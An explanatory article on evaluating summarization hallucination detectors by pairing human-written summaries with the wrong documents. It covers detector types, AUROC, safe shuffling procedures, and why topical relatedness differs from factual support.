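# Testing hallucination detectors on summaries paired with the wrong documents

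## Faithful summaries and how hallucination detectors are scored

Language models summarize news stories, meeting notes, medical records and search results, and some of what they write has no basis in the source text. A hallucination detector is a program that scores how well a document supports a summary. Testing a detector requires summaries already known to contain hallucinations. One easy way to get them is to take summaries written by people and pair them with the wrong documents.

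### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if its source document supports every statement in it. Content that the document contradicts, or gives no grounds for, is a hallucination. Factuality, meaning truth about the world, is a separate property, and the two come apart easily. Suppose a newspaper prints this invented item:

> The city council of Ghent voted on Tuesday to close the Meadow Bridge to cars for six weeks, after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Cyclists and pedestrians can still cross.

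Here are three possible summaries of it:

- Summary A: Ghent will close a bridge to cars for six weeks after engineers found cracks in its supports.
- Summary B: Ghent will close a bridge to cars and cyclists for six weeks after engineers found cracks in its supports.
- Summary C: The Belgian city of Ghent will close a bridge to cars for six weeks.

Summary A is faithful, and would be even if the reporter had got the whole story wrong. Summary B contradicts the item, since cyclists can still cross. Summary C adds the word "Belgian", which is true because Ghent is in Belgium. But the item doesn't indicate which country the city is in, so the word is a hallucination under the definition above.

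Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called errors like the one in B intrinsic, because they misrepresent material from the document, and additions like the one in C extrinsic. Their annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles by four models. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also false. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reported instead that much hallucinated content is true. The results may differ partly because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one wrong name could make a summary count as false even if it also added a correct date, while Cao and colleagues judged individual names and other entities.

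Other tasks are judged by a different standard. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A summarization researcher might count that as a hallucination, but one testing general knowledge might not. Summaries are usually judged against the document, regardless of outside facts.

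Even so, people disagree about how much background knowledge a reader may bring. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, dealt with this by giving cases like Summary C a class of their own. Write $D$ for the document, $E$ for knowledge of the outside world, $s$ for a sentence of the summary, and $\vDash$ for "logically implies". Their main classes are then:

| Class | Condition | Example for the Ghent item |
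|---|---|---|
| Supported | $D \vDash s$ | Summary A |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | Summary B |
| Fabricated | $D$ implies neither $s$ nor $\neg s$, and $E \cup D \nvDash s$ | "Repairs will cost two million euros." |
| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $E \cup D \vDash s$ | Summary C |

The last class made up about 9% of the sentences they labelled, averaged over the models that wrote them. In one case, a model's summary said the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won six Masters titles, while the article mentioned only six green jackets. Readers who know that Masters winners receive a green jacket would see the claim as fully supported, but others may see no support for it.

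### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors count the words or phrases that two texts share, and ROUGE is the standard score of this type. Embedding scores such as BERTScore turn the words into vectors first, so that a paraphrase can also match. Both usually compare a summary with a human-written one, though a tester can compare it with the document instead. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) point out in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* that neither can detect factual inconsistencies. The Ghent item shows why word overlap can't. Of the 17 words in Summary A, 15 occur in the item (88%). Summary B, which is false, adds "and cyclists". Both words occur in the item, so Summary B scores higher, with 17 of 19 (89%).

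Entailment models compare the meaning of two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found that the results depend heavily on how much text the model compares at once. In their example, the last of three summary sentences had no support, yet a model that read the whole document and the whole summary together put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then compared every document sentence with every summary sentence and kept the highest score for each summary sentence. Those scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which made the unsupported sentence easy to identify and lowered the average to 0.67.

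Question-answering detectors generate questions from the summary, answer each one from both the summary and the document, and compare the answers. In Gilhuly and Shahzad's version, the questions are yes-or-no, and the detector counts a hallucination when a question can be answered from the summary but not from the document.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the document, the summary and a request for a verdict. The wording of the request matters because a judge may confuse whether the document supports the summary with whether the summary is true. One prompt in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) asks for separate true-or-false answers on faithfulness and factuality.

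A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, so it needs a model whose internals they can inspect. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, note that some probes can run on a different model from the one that wrote the text. Such probes can therefore also check human-written summaries.

In an early comparison, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment correlated best with human judgments of faithfulness, at 0.43, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE on single words, 0.19 for BERTScore and 0.04 for question answering. They suspected that several problems had compounded to weaken the question-answering result. The question generator had learned from human-written text but was applied to model-written summaries, and when a summary contained a hallucination, the questions could contain it too. They also thought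 that matching answers were a poor sign of faithfulness for one-sentence summaries like the ones they tested. The comparison used 2020 models, and the question-answering figure in particular may not reflect how well the method works with current ones.

### Why a test needs labelled hallucinations

Running a detector only on faithful summaries shows how often it raises false alarms, but not how many hallucinations it misses. So a test set also needs negatives, which are examples labelled hallucinated.

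The most realistic negatives are natural errors, which a model makes while doing its ordinary task, but they are slow to find. Ding and colleagues found hallucinations in about 6% of the sentences that GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, wrote in summaries. At that rate, an annotator checks about 17 sentences for each hallucination found. In the team's experience, the slowest part was locating the relevant evidence in the document. An invented detail has no such evidence, so the annotator has to search until satisfied that there is none. Laban and colleagues note that dataset builders often collect several summaries of the same document to spread the effort of reading it.

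Paying people to annotate summaries costs modest sums but yields small datasets. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) spent over $750 on crowdworkers for 420 text-summary pairs. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) paid seven proofreaders $325 each to read 100 articles and rank three summaries of each, which took them 10 to 13 hours. Whole books cost far more per summary. In *FABLES* (2024), a single annotation cost $200 to $250 per book and took around ten hours. A tester who moves to a new subject, language or summarizer has to pay for annotation again.

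Paying for human labels doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Two trained annotators at $25 an hour agreed on 91.8% of responses in *RAGTruth* (2024), but on only 78.8% when they had to mark the exact words at fault. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the ordinary annotators had passed, and missed 11 that the annotators had caught. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined cases from two older sets of labelled news summaries where two language-model judges agreed with each other but not with the human label. Reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 such cases from one set and 55 of 63 from the other. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, but the original labels were clearly far from perfect.

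Language models can do the labelling for less money than people. The question-answering dataset in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) cost $535 to label with GPT-4o, compared with the paper's rough estimate of $3,000 for the human labels in the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*. But when a model supplies the labels, a detector's score partly measures its agreement with that model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels practical but noisy and keeps human-verified labels as the standard for test sets.

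### Turning scores into a grade

Suppose a detector has scored six summaries, with higher scores meaning more faithful.

| Summary | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | faithful | 0.9 |
| 2 | faithful | 0.8 |
| 3 | hallucinated | 0.6 |
| 4 | faithful | 0.4 |
| 5 | hallucinated | 0.4 |
| 6 | hallucinated | 0.1 |

A user picks a threshold and flags every summary that scores below it. Recall on hallucinations is the share of hallucinated examples flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of faithful examples flagged. A threshold of 0.5 flags summaries 4, 5 and 6. That catches two of the three hallucinations, for a recall of 0.67, and wrongly flags one of the three faithful summaries, for a false alarm rate of 0.33. A threshold of 0.3 flags only summary 6, so recall drops to 0.33 and there are no false alarms. At 0.7, the detector catches all three hallucinations and still raises one false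 alarm.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector ranks faithful examples above negatives, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a random faithful example scores above a random negative, with ties counted as half.

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{faithful}} > s_{\text{negative}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{faithful}} = s_{\text{negative}})$$

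Three faithful examples and three negatives make nine pairs to compare. Summaries 1 and 2 each rank above all three negatives, which gives six points. Summary 4 ranks below summary 3, ties with summary 5 for half a point and ranks above summary 6 for one point, which adds 1.5. The AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that any particular threshold works. Squaring every score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but lowers summary 3's score from 0.6 to 0.36, so a threshold of 0.5 now flags it.

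Many papers also report precision, the share of flagged examples that really are hallucinated, which depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set. In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on a set with equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated examples. The most accurate had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.76, so its false alarm rate was about 0.29. In one of the news sets that Atasoy and colleagues re-examined, 18.4% of summaries are hallucinated. At that rate, a detector with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of about 0.42, meaning more than half its alarms would be false.

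Papers also differ on which class they call positive, so a careless reader can get a result backwards. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, treat hallucination as the positive class, and a higher score means more risk. Laban and colleagues count consistent summaries as positive. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), an AUROC above 0.5 means that a feature is associated with correct answers. Reversing both the labels and the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, but reversing only one turns the 0.83 above into 0.17. Recall also changes meaning, because with faithful summaries as the positive class it equals one minus the false alarm rate.

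### Negatives without annotators

All of these measures rely on the labels being correct, and the cheapest way to get labels is without annotators. Many summarization datasets supply each document with a human-written reference summary, and testers generally assume that the two agree. A document with its own reference summary is a matched pair, labelled faithful. Emery and colleagues made their hallucinated summarization examples by randomly reassigning reference summaries to unrelated documents. These mismatched pairs can be labelled hallucinated without an annotator, because a summary of one news story will almost never be faithful to another. But they differ greatly from Summary B, where two added words make a correct sentence false, so a detector that scores close to 1.0 on mismatched pairs may still miss errors like that one.

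## How mismatched pairs are made and why testers use them

### Building the pairs

To make mismatched pairs, a tester needs only a dataset of documents with reference summaries and a way to shuffle a list. Suppose the dataset consists of the Ghent bridge story and three other invented news stories.

| Item | Reference summary |
|---|---|
| 1. Bridge closure | Ghent will close a bridge to cars for six weeks after engineers found cracks in its supports. |
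| 2. Hospital ward | A hospital in Leeds has opened a children's ward with 40 beds. |
| 3. Ferry strike | A ferry strike has left 300 passengers stranded on Naxos. |
| 4. Swimming record | A 16-year-old from Brisbane has broken the national 200-metre freestyle record. |

The four stories paired with their own summaries are matched pairs, which serve as the faithful examples. To make the hallucinated examples, the tester shuffles the summaries and reassigns them to the stories. If the shuffle produces the order 3, 2, 4, 1, the bridge story gets the ferry summary, the ferry story gets the swimming summary, and the swimming story gets the bridge summary. Those three pairs are usable as hallucinated examples, but the hospital story gets its own summary back, so labelling that pair hallucinated would be a mistake.

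So the procedure must never pair a summary with its own document. The order 4, 3, 1, 2 meets this requirement. The resulting set has eight examples, four under each label, made from four documents and four summaries.

Some researchers also train detectors on pairs like these. The safe order is then to split the documents into training and test sets first and shuffle the summaries separately within each set. With items 1 and 2 for training and items 3 and 4 for testing, the only possible changes are to swap the summaries of 1 and 2 and to swap those of 3 and 4. If the tester instead built all eight examples first and split them at random, the bridge story might appear in training with its own summary and in the test with the swimming summary. A detector that had memorized the right summary for that story could reject the other one without comparing it with the story.

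Data used to choose a threshold also counts as training data. *LatentAudit* (2026), which tests a monitor for answers based on retrieved text, chose its threshold on one part of the data and kept it fixed when scoring the rest.

### How often a summary comes back

An unrestricted random shuffle of $n$ summaries gives each one a $1/n$ chance of being paired with its own document. The expected number of correctly matched pairs is therefore $n \times 1/n = 1$, regardless of the dataset's size.

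The chance that no summary comes back hardly depends on size either. For any $k$ particular summaries, the chance that all of them stay in place is $(n-k)!/n!$. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ ways to choose the $k$ summaries, so these chances add up to $1/k!$. Alternately subtracting and adding them, to correct for cases counted more than once, gives

$$P(\text{none comes back}) = 1 - \frac{1}{1!} + \frac{1}{2!} - \frac{1}{3!} + \cdots + \frac{(-1)^n}{n!} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.368$$

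When four summaries are shuffled at random among their documents, the chance that none keeps its own document is 0.375, or 9 of the 24 possible orders. A tester who shuffles once and doesn't check will therefore label at least one matching pair as mismatched about 63% of the time.

In a large set this does little harm. Suppose one summary is paired with its own document again, and a perfect detector scores every supported summary 1 and every unsupported one 0. The mislabelled example ties with all $n$ faithful examples, which lowers the AUROC from 1 to $1 - 1/(2n)$. The AUROC is then 0.875 with four pairs and 0.9995 with a thousand.

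Still, the fault is easy to fix. The tester can keep shuffling until no summary is in its original place, which takes about 2.7 shuffles on average for a set of almost any size. Another method needs only one shuffle. The tester puts the items in random order and gives each document the summary of the next item, with the last document taking the first item's summary. If the random order is 3, 1, 4, 2, the ferry story gets the bridge summary, the bridge story gets the swimming summary, the swimming story gets the hospital summary and the hospital story gets the ferry summary.

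Shifting can't produce every arrangement that redrawing can. With four items, it produces only six of the nine valid orders because it never makes two documents exchange summaries. This shouldn't matter for a detector test, since under both methods each summary is equally likely to land on any of the other documents. Skipping the shuffle before the shift is riskier, because many datasets are sorted by date or subject, and a summary may be paired with an article about the same event.

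### Accidental matches

Never pairing a summary with its own document doesn't guarantee that every label is right. If a second newspaper also reported the closure of the Meadow Bridge, the bridge summary could be paired with that report and be faithful to it.

With random reassignment, the risk depends on how much of the dataset concerns the same events. If each of 10,000 articles had one near-duplicate, each summary would have a 1 in 9,999 chance of being paired with the duplicate, so the tester should expect about one wrong label. The risk is higher in small or clustered collections. *From Single to Multi* (2024), a study of summaries that draw on several documents, used ten topics of 100 documents each, and documents within a topic share some of their main points. If each of those 1,000 documents had its own summary, random reassignment would pair about 10% of the summaries with another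 document on the same topic. Most of those pairs would still deserve the label, since few of the documents would support the whole summary. But some of the summaries would be wrong about only one or two details, unlike a summary about a ferry paired with a story about a bridge.

Documents with several summaries cause a similar problem. The dataset BookSum, which *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* drew on in 2025, has separate summaries for whole books, chapters and paragraphs. If a tester shuffles all three kinds together, a chapter summary might land on the full text of the same book, which supports every word of it. A check for summaries that return to their original row would miss this because the row numbers differ. Other datasets have several documents for each summary. *SueNes* (Bao, Luo and colleagues, 2020) used one of these for testing, a set of human-rated news summaries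 called TAC2010. Each summary covers ten articles, any of which may support part of it.

Testers should group documents about the same event or book and never pair a summary with another document from its own group. Keeping only one document per group before the shuffle is simpler and also prevents these pairings. Testers should also keep each group whole when they split the data, or a near-duplicate of a training article will end up in the test set.

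Groups of related documents aren't always known in advance. To check quickly for accidental matches, testers can rank the mismatched pairs by how many names and words the summary and document share, then read the top few dozen. If a pair does match, reassigning its summary is better than deleting the pair, for a reason explained below. Discarding every high-overlap pair unread would remove the hardest negatives along with the wrong labels. Using the detector under test to choose which pairs to drop would be worse, because that would delete the mismatches it fails to flag.

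### Other procedures that involve shuffling or swapping

Several other methods have similar names, and only one of them creates anything like a mismatched pair.

Reordering a summary's sentences does not change its facts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) asked a model to reorder a summary's sentences without altering the meaning. A sound detector should give the reordered summary about the same score as the original. Bao and colleagues suggest scrambling sentences to teach a model to recognize incoherent writing.

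A permutation test checks whether a score could be luck by shuffling the labels while leaving the texts in place. The six scored summaries in the previous section, three labelled faithful and three hallucinated, gave an AUROC of 0.83. Of the 20 ways to assign those labels to the six scores, three give an AUROC of 0.83 or more. Random labels would therefore do as well 15% of the time, so six examples are too few to show that the detector works. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) applied this kind of test to detectors with high reported scores, using 30 random shuffles of the labels per test.

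Swapping names changes words in a summary but keeps the summary paired with its own document. "Bruges will close a bridge to cars for six weeks" names the wrong city but matches the Ghent item in nearly every other respect, so it is a much harder negative than the ferry summary.

Bao and colleagues used a method in between. To make training data, they replaced some of a summary's words or sentences with text from other summaries, and set the target score to the share left intact. A summary with 30% of its words replaced got a target of 0.7. If every sentence were replaced, the target would be zero and the example would be close to a mismatched pair.

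Testers can also keep the text and change the document. *LatentAudit* did this for answers based on retrieved passages. Its main test had 2,000 examples per subject area, half of them hallucinated, which were made by replacing the retrieved text with passages that contradicted it. Another test expanded 400 faithful examples per dataset into four versions each, including one with passages on a similar topic from the wrong source. Replacing documents at random gives the same kind of pair as reassigning summaries, while choosing contradictory or similar passages takes more work and gives harder examples.

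### What testers gain

The most obvious benefit is saved labor, since nobody has to read anything except perhaps a few suspicious pairs. Bao and colleagues noted in 2020 that the main datasets of human-rated summaries each covered no more than 100 news articles or groups of articles. Any summarization dataset, in any language or field, can supply thousands of mismatched pairs.

Mismatching can produce far more pairs than there are documents. Pairing each of a thousand summaries with the 999 wrong documents gives 999,000 possible negatives. Because these pairs reuse the same thousand documents and their summaries, they carry much less information than 999,000 independent examples would, and a margin of error that ignores this will be too small. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a similar problem because one answer could contain several marked errors,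 so they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole answers. With mismatched pairs, the natural unit to resample is the document.

Mismatched pairs are also quick to make, which helps when someone building a new summarizer has hardly any examples of its mistakes. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) tests with synthetic hallucinations because of this shortage, and argues that even a well-defined system with a trained developer will lack negative examples at first. The paper accepts that natural errors are more valuable. It also tailored its synthetic errors to be subtle, which random mismatches are not, so its argument supports early testing in general more than this particular method.

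A less obvious benefit is that every summary appears once under each label. If a detector's score depends only on the summary, each summary gets the same score both times, and the two classes contain exactly the same list of scores. Write $f(s_i)$ for the score of summary $i$. For any two summaries, either $f(s_i)$ beats $f(s_j)$ in one comparison and loses in the reverse one, or they tie in both. A summary compared with itself always ties. With ties counted as half, the total over all $n^2$ comparisons is $n^2/2$, so

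$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{n^2/2}{n^2} = 0.5$$

This holds exactly for any $f$, so a detector that ignores the document can't use the summary's length, writing style, grammar or plausibility to tell the labels apart. A detector that ignores the summary can't tell them apart either, because each document also appears once under each label.

Synthetic hallucinations often lack this property. HaluEval is a widely used set of questions and answers in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), those answers averaged 66 characters and the clean ones 14. About 90% of the clean answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. A rule that flags any answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag about 10% of the clean answers, without using the question or any source text. Hussain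 and Kantarcioglu reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval with a baseline that used only the wording of the answers.

Cues of this kind can be less visible than length. Kumar and colleagues gave a language-model judge claims from summaries of long documents, with and without the document. Its balanced accuracy was 0.689 without the document and 0.700 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on hallucinations and the share of faithful examples not flagged, and chance is 0.5. They suspect that the judge couldn't make use of such a long text. But it also scored well above chance without the document, so something in the claims themselves, or the judge's existing knowledge of the world, must have helped. On mismatched pairs, a judge without the document would score 0.5, and any score above that would come from comparing the two texts.

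Mismatched pairs also don't need a fluency check, since a person wrote every summary and each one appears in both classes. By contrast, *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* used GPT-4o to insert invented sentences into summaries, then used a small language model to check that the altered summaries still read fluently.

Testers can easily lose the balance by accident. Deleting a mismatched pair leaves its summary in the faithful class only, so it is better to pair that summary with another wrong document. Some sets use half the summaries for matched pairs and the other half for mismatched ones. The two halves are alike on average, but in a small set one half may have longer or better-written summaries. Each summary can be reused several times if all of them are reused equally often.

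### Why a sound detector should pass

The last argument for mismatched pairs is that any detector worth using should handle them correctly. A detector that doesn't score a faithful summary above a summary of some other document isn't measuring how well the document supports the summary, whatever its score on other tests. Researchers call passing this test a necessary condition. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) includes a stricter version among its requirements for such metrics, under which no candidate summary should score lower than a random one.

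The argument works in one direction only, since a program that merely checked for shared names would pass easily too.

The test has revealed a problem in at least one case, even though the task looks easy. *Just ClozE!* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the method from *GO FIGURE* to compare several detectors, including FactCC, a classifier trained on synthetic errors, and the paper's own detector, ClozE. ClozE blanks out names and noun phrases in the summary, has a model fill the blanks using the document, and checks whether the answers agree. The detectors scored reference summaries and random text on two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. XSum's one-sentence summaries reword their articles much more heavily than CNN/DailyMail's summaries do.

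| Detector | CNN/DailyMail: reference | CNN/DailyMail: random | XSum: reference | XSum: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 44.04 | 22.29 | 22.40 | 23.68 |
| SummaC | 27.14 | −18.87 | −33.35 | −43.16 |
| FEQA | 37.56 | 0.58 | 27.87 | 1.18 |
| QuestEval | 34.63 | 0.68 | 19.95 | 0.23 |
| QAFactEval | 46.63 | 0.01 | 14.70 | 0.00 |
| ClozE (RoBERTa version) | 70.10 | 18.77 | 65.00 | 35.95 |

The detectors use different scales, so only scores in the same row can be compared. FactCC scored random text above the reference summaries on XSum, but every other detector in the study scored the reference summaries higher on both datasets. SummaC is the entailment method of Laban and colleagues, and FEQA, QuestEval and QAFactEval are question-answering detectors.

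FactCC's scores for random text were nearly the same on the two datasets, at 22.29 and 23.68, but its score for the references fell by half. FactCC therefore seems to have had trouble recognizing support for heavily reworded summaries, and Li and colleagues likewise conclude that it isn't robust on such text. The references may also be part of the problem, because human-written summaries can be unfaithful. But the other detectors still scored the same kind of references above random text.

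The reversal is small, at 1.28 points, and the averages don't show how often FactCC ranked an individual pair wrongly. *GO FIGURE* also uses a single random summary, so a different draw might have produced the correct order by a slight margin. That would still be a poor result, since a useful detector should separate faithful summaries from irrelevant text by a wide margin.

Comparing random text with reference summaries into which the testers had inserted errors is more telling. On XSum, FactCC gave an average score of 11.34 to summaries with three wrong names or other entities, and 5.67 to those with three errors of other kinds. It scored random text at least twice as high as either, probably because it had learned to spot the kind of small alterations in its training data, which included few or no wholly irrelevant summaries. Even with small alterations, though, *BUMP* (2022) found FactCC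 among the worst detectors at scoring an altered summary below the original.

SummaC's results show why the stricter *GO FIGURE* requirement may be too demanding. On XSum, SummaC gave −43.58 to references with one inserted error that didn't involve a name, slightly below the −43.16 it gave to random text. This isn't obviously a defect, because an inserted error can contradict the article, while irrelevant text mostly contains claims the article doesn't address, and it may be reasonable for a detector to score contradiction lower. The order of these two scores doesn't affect AUROC, which only compares positives with negatives.

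ClozE gave random text on XSum an oddly high score of 35.95, more than half the score of the references. The model could probably guess many of the blanks from the rest of the sentence, without the article. ClozE meets the necessary condition on average, but part of its score doesn't depend on whether the article supports the summary.

These detectors are now several years old, and many testers use language-model judges instead. The judges don't always base their grades on the text they are given either. Every judge in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) became substantially less accurate when the experimenters swapped the reference answer it was supposed to grade against.

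Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a mismatched-pair test. They gave a judge answers from *RAGTruth* along with the source passages of a different question, chosen to match in task and length. On answers that human annotators had found free of errors, the judge made 20.9 complaints per answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the right passages and 12.4 when it had none. They count all of these complaints as false positives, which makes sense for their purpose because the answers were faithful to their real sources. In a mismatched-pair test, the answers would be checked against the wrong passages, so most complaints about lack of support would be correct. By that standard, the judge was right to make more complaints when it had the wrong passages. But 7.5 complaints per error-free answer with the right passages is a lot, and a tester who checked only whether the judge made more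 complaints about mismatched pairs would miss this.

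## Topical relatedness is not factual support

When a summary is paired with the wrong document, the document doesn't support the summary, and the two texts are also about different things. A detector can label the pair correctly just by detecting the difference in topic, which is much easier than checking the facts.

### Two separate properties

Support is a matter of logic: either the document implies every statement in the summary or it doesn't. Relatedness is a matter of degree, namely how far the two texts share topic, names and vocabulary. One crude measure of relatedness is the share of the summary's words that occur in the document. Here are four summaries paired with the Ghent bridge item:

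| Summary | Supported? | Related? | Words found in the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent will close a bridge to cars for six weeks after engineers found cracks in its supports. | Yes | Strongly | 15 of 17 |
| Ghent will close a bridge to cars for eight weeks after engineers found cracks in its supports. | No | Strongly | 14 of 17 |
| Local politicians have made a decision. | Yes | Weakly | 0 of 6 |
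| A ferry strike has left 300 passengers stranded on Naxos. | No | No | 1 of 10 |

The item supports the sentence about local politicians, since a city council voted, but thousands of other news stories would support it too. The sentence scores lower on word overlap than the ferry summary, which shares the word "on" with the item. An embedding score would probably rank the two correctly, because a vote is closer in meaning to a decision than to a ferry strike. It would be less reliable at catching the wrong number, since "six weeks" and "eight weeks" are close in meaning.

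Support can also hold in only one direction, whereas relatedness is roughly symmetric. The Ghent item supports the first summary, but the summary doesn't support the item, because the item adds that the vote took place on a Tuesday.

### What a classifier learns from the pairs

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones, with equal numbers of each. Write $p(s \mid d)$ for the probability that a person summarizing document $d$ writes summary $s$, and $p(s)$ for the average of that probability over all the documents in the collection. A matched pair $(d, s)$ then turns up with probability $p(d)\,p(s \mid d)$. In a mismatched pair the summary has nothing to do with the document, so the probability is $p(d)\,p(s)$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is matched are

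$$\frac{P(\text{matched} \mid d, s)}{P(\text{mismatched} \mid d, s)} = \frac{p(d)\,p(s \mid d)}{p(d)\,p(s)} = \frac{p(s \mid d)}{p(s)}$$

The logarithm of this ratio, $\log p(s \mid d)/p(s)$, is the pointwise mutual information of $d$ and $s$. It is positive when the document makes the summary more likely than usual. No classifier can outperform one that computes it exactly on this task. Using several mismatched pairs for each matched one would lower all the odds by the same factor without changing the ranking. The formula ignores the rule that a mismatched pair never contains a summary and its own document, but this matters little in a large collection.

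The result is well known in machine learning. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020) derived it in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* for a classifier that decides whether two half-documents came from the same document. According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), the best possible score under two other training methods is based on the same log ratio. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) notes that word vectors learned by telling real neighbouring words from random ones also approximate this log ratio.

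An invented collection of 10,000 news stories shows how errors affect this quantity. The collection covers 1,000 subjects, such as bridge closures in Ghent, with ten stories on each. The ten stories on a subject differ only in one number, which is 6 in five of them and 8 in the other five. Each summary names the subject and gives the number, which the summary writers get right 99% of the time.

If the closure in a Ghent story lasts six weeks, the story's own summary contains "six weeks" with probability 0.99. A summary drawn at random from the whole collection is about Ghent and contains "six weeks" with probability 5 in 10,000, or 0.0005. The odds are 0.99/0.0005, or 1,980 to 1. For "eight weeks" they are 0.01/0.0005, or 20 to 1. If writers very occasionally produce the vague sentence about local politicians instead, equally often for each of the 1,000 stories it fits and never for the rest,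 its odds are 10 to 1.

| Summary paired with the six-week story | Supported? | Odds that the pair is matched |
|---|---|---|
| Right number | Yes | 1,980 to 1 |
| Wrong number | No | 20 to 1 |
| Vague sentence | Yes | 10 to 1 |
| Ferry strike | No | 0 |

The wrong number cuts the ideal classifier's odds of a match by a factor of 99. But the classifier still gives the wrong summary a 95% chance of being matched, because a Ghent summary with one wrong number is still far more likely to belong to a Ghent story than to any other. It also ranks the wrong summary above the vague sentence, even though the vague sentence is true. A sentence that fitted every document equally well would have odds of 1 to 1, however well the documents supported it.

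The classifier can detect the error at all only because eight weeks is the correct figure in other Ghent stories. If the collection had only one story about a bridge in Ghent, a summary with the wrong number would be 99 times rarer than the right one, both for that story and overall. The two effects would cancel, so both versions would get odds of exactly 10,000 to 1, and even a perfect solution to the matching task would not detect the mistake.

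A real classifier can score almost perfectly on this test without coming close to the ideal. Suppose one ignores the numbers and checks only whether the document and summary have the same subject. It fails to separate a mismatched pair from a matched one only when the summary is paired with another story about the same subject, which happens 9 times in 9,999, so its AUROC is 0.99955. Checking the number as well raises that to 0.99979. On a test that compared right numbers with wrong ones, the first classifier would score 0.5 and the second 1.0.

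Training on mismatched pairs has the same weakness. Only about five in every 10,000 mismatched pairs in this collection have the right subject and the wrong number, so a classifier that learned to compare numbers would improve its results on those five and almost no others.

Tosh and colleagues describe an extreme case in which topic is all there is to learn. Suppose each text has one topic, and that two halves of a document have nothing in common beyond it. Applied to documents and summaries, their result is

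$$\frac{p(s \mid d)}{p(s)} = \frac{\sum_k P(\text{topic } k \mid d)\; p(s \mid \text{topic } k)}{p(s)}$$

The document appears on the right-hand side only through its topic probabilities. Two documents with the same probabilities would therefore get the same odds with any summary, even if one had "six weeks" where the other had "eight weeks". This suited Tosh and colleagues, who wanted an easy way to extract topics from unlabelled text. Real summaries break the assumption because their writers copy details from the document, and the ideal classifier can use those details as well as the topic. But topic and names are usually enough to tell whether a summary and a document belong together.

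The problem is partly how a classifier makes its estimate. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) uses the same quantity to score the faithfulness of chatbot replies based on a document, but calculates it from a language model's probabilities. It compares how likely the reply is with and without the document, given the conversation so far. An unfaithful reply should be about as likely either way and so score low. A language model is trained to predict each word, including the number in "six weeks", which encourages it to use the details, while the classifier is trained only to judge whether two texts belong together.

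Even with good probability estimates, mutual information measures how much a summary reveals about its source, not whether the summary is accurate. *COSMIC* (2024) grades summarizers by their mutual information, averaged over sources and summaries. It shows that a high value limits how often a task gives different results on the summaries than on the sources. That is a reasonable test of usefulness, but a summarizer that swapped "six" and "eight" everywhere would have the same mutual information as an accurate one, because a reader who knew about the swap could recover every number.

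### The same problem in language-model training

Researchers ran into this problem in 2018 and 2019 while training language models. Google's *BERT* (2018) learned partly from next-sentence prediction, in which the model received two passages, A and B, and judged whether B followed A. Half the time it did, and half the time B was a random passage from the training text. The finished model was right 97% to 98% of the time. The paper reported that the task helped the model with question answering and with judging whether one sentence implies another.

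Later studies found the benefit unreliable, and some developers dropped the task. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, suggested that it was too easy. A passage from another document differs from the real continuation in both topic and coherence, so a model can learn to spot the change of topic without learning how sentences connect. Their version of the task kept the positive examples but made each negative by swapping the order of two consecutive passages. Both passages then come from the same document, so topic can't reveal the answer.

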